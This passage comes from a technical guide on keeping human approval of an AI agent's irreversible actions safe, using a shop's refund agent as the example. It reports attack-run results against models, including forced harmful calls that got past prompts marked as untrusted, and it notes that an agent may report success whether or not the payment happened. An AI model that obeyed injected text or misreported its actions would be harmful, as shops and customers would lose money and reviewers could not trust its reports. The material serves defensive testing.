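| Qwen3 Max | 17 of 48 | 18 of 48 | 26 of 48 |

None of the 864 attack runs in this experiment caused harm. Most of the recovered work came from allowing three uses, not from the template. However, chance may explain part of these differences, because DeepSeek completed 20 tasks under strict approval in the first experiment and only 12 under the same approval in the second.

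Whether the protection is worth its drawbacks depends on the threat. Without it, attacks succeeded in only eight of 288 runs across the two models. For DeepSeek, marking untrusted text in the prompt also prevented every attack and preserved 41 of the 48 ordinary tasks. But when the researchers forced harmful calls in 44 cases with Qwen, 29 got past the marked prompts and none got past AID-Guard. For the shop, three uses would be too many for a 180-euro refund, but a template with a total limit could work for small refunds.

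### A test procedure

The shop can test its own sequence with a copy of its systems and a payment service in test mode. Each trial has five steps:

1. Create an order and let the agent propose the refund. Wait until the run pauses.
2. Make one change, or none.
3. Approve the call and resume the run.
4. Record whether money moved, how much, to which card and how many times. Take this from the payment service's records, because an agent may report success either way.
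5. Restore the original data before the next trial.

Zheng and colleagues paired each harmful change with a harmless one that looked similar to the software. In one pair, a failed validation and an audit update each moved a record from version 17 to version 18. For the refund, each kind of drift could have such a pair:

| Kind of drift | Harmful change | Harmless change |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A colleague refunds 100 euros | A colleague refunds 20 euros |
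| Reference | The customer adds a new card | The customer renames the same card |
| Permission | The agent loses the right to issue refunds | The agent loses the right to edit product pages |
| Rule | The limit falls to 150 euros | The limit falls to 190 euros |
| Tool | The new version reads amounts in cents | The new version corrects a log message |
| Other work | The day's refunds reach 850 of 1,000 euros | The day's refunds reach 800 euros |
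| Time | The payment service's refund period ends | The period has an hour left |

The recheck described earlier requires version 3.2 of the tool, so it would stop the refund after the harmless update. The shop may accept that if it rarely updates the tool.

Further trials test the approval itself and failures of the software:

| Trial | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Nothing changes | One payment of 180 euros |
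| Software changes the amount to 190 euros after approval | No payment |
| The approval expires before the run resumes | No payment |
| Somebody resumes the approved run twice | One payment |
| Somebody restores the state saved before the payment and resumes again | One payment |
| The guardrail crashes or the database is down | No payment, and an alert |

The two trials of repeated resumption can give different results. Kodathala and colleagues found five systems where an approval worked only once during a normal run but allowed a second execution after someone restored an earlier state. One of them, Agno, had fixed a simpler fault, where repeating the same call ran it twice, but had not fixed this one.

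The trial should also include an action completed before the pause, such as adding a note to the order. In one setup in *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses*, resuming repeated an earlier edit to a software project whether the reviewer had approved or rejected the pending call. After approval, the duplicate edit stopped the project from compiling. In another setup, which saved the result of each completed call, the edit happened only once.

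The shop should also vary the timing of the changes, making some before the approval, some between the approval and the recheck, and some between the recheck and the write. The last group needs a test version of the refund function that pauses between the recheck and the write, since a change will rarely happen then by chance.

### Measuring the results

The trials with paired changes give two error rates. The *missed-drift rate* is the share of harmful changes after which the action still ran. The *overblocking rate* is the share of harmless changes after which the software stopped the action.

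Suppose the shop tests 60 harmful and 200 harmless changes. The recheck stops the refund after 57 of the harmful ones and 40 of the harmless ones:

- Missed drift: 3 / 60 = 5%
- Overblocking: 40 / 200 = 20%
- Further requests, if every stop leads to one: 57 + 40 = 97

Harmless changes caused 40 of the 97 further requests, or 41%. That proportion will differ in production because the mix of harmful and harmless changes will be different. Suppose that among 1,000 approved refunds, 20 have a harmful change during the wait and 180 have a harmless one. With the same error rates, the recheck would miss one harmful change and stop 55 refunds, 36 of them (65%) needlessly.

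The error rates should therefore use the number of changes of each type, not the number of refunds. Zheng and colleagues found that the same version check needlessly stopped 4.8% of all attempts when 10% of the competing changes were harmless, and 45.5% when 70% were.

An average missed-drift rate can hide a higher rate for one type of change. If ten of the 60 harmful changes affected permissions and all three misses were among them, the missed-drift rate for permissions would be 30%. Small tests are also imprecise. With three misses in 60 independent trials, the 95% interval for the missed-drift rate runs from about 2% to 14%. Even with no misses, the true rate could be almost 5%.

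### What to log in production

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) describes an audit log for irreversible actions with records of the request, the decision and the execution or error. A shared request identifier connects them. For the refund, the shop should add a record of the recheck:

| Record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Request | Time, call and snapshot |
| Decision | Reviewer, time, answer and the facts on the screen |
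| Recheck | Time, current facts, the result of each test and any check that could not finish |
| Outcome | Payment, error or refusal, and what the software did next |

If a refusal leads to another request, the new request should include the old one's identifier. The shop can then count how many requests each refund needed and measure how long the customer waited.

A company should keep its audit records longer than the detailed traces that developers use to find faults. Agno's *human approval* recommends storing the two separately. Otherwise, the company may delete its audit records too early or pay to keep every trace.

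Production data doesn't label changes as harmful or harmless, so an employee has to judge a sample. To find overblocking, the employee can start with stopped refunds that a reviewer later approved without changes. Some of those stops were still right, for example if the reviewer wanted to see a new card before accepting it.

Missed drift is harder to find because the refund goes through. The employee can look for paid refunds where the order, a permission or a rule changed between the first check and the payment, and judge whether each should have gone through. The employee should also review some refunds with no recorded change, in case the log leaves out a fact that matters.

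The shop can try a new test by logging its result without letting it stop refunds, as CommitGuard does in its logging mode. After a few weeks, an employee can review the refunds the test would have stopped and judge whether stopping them would have been right.
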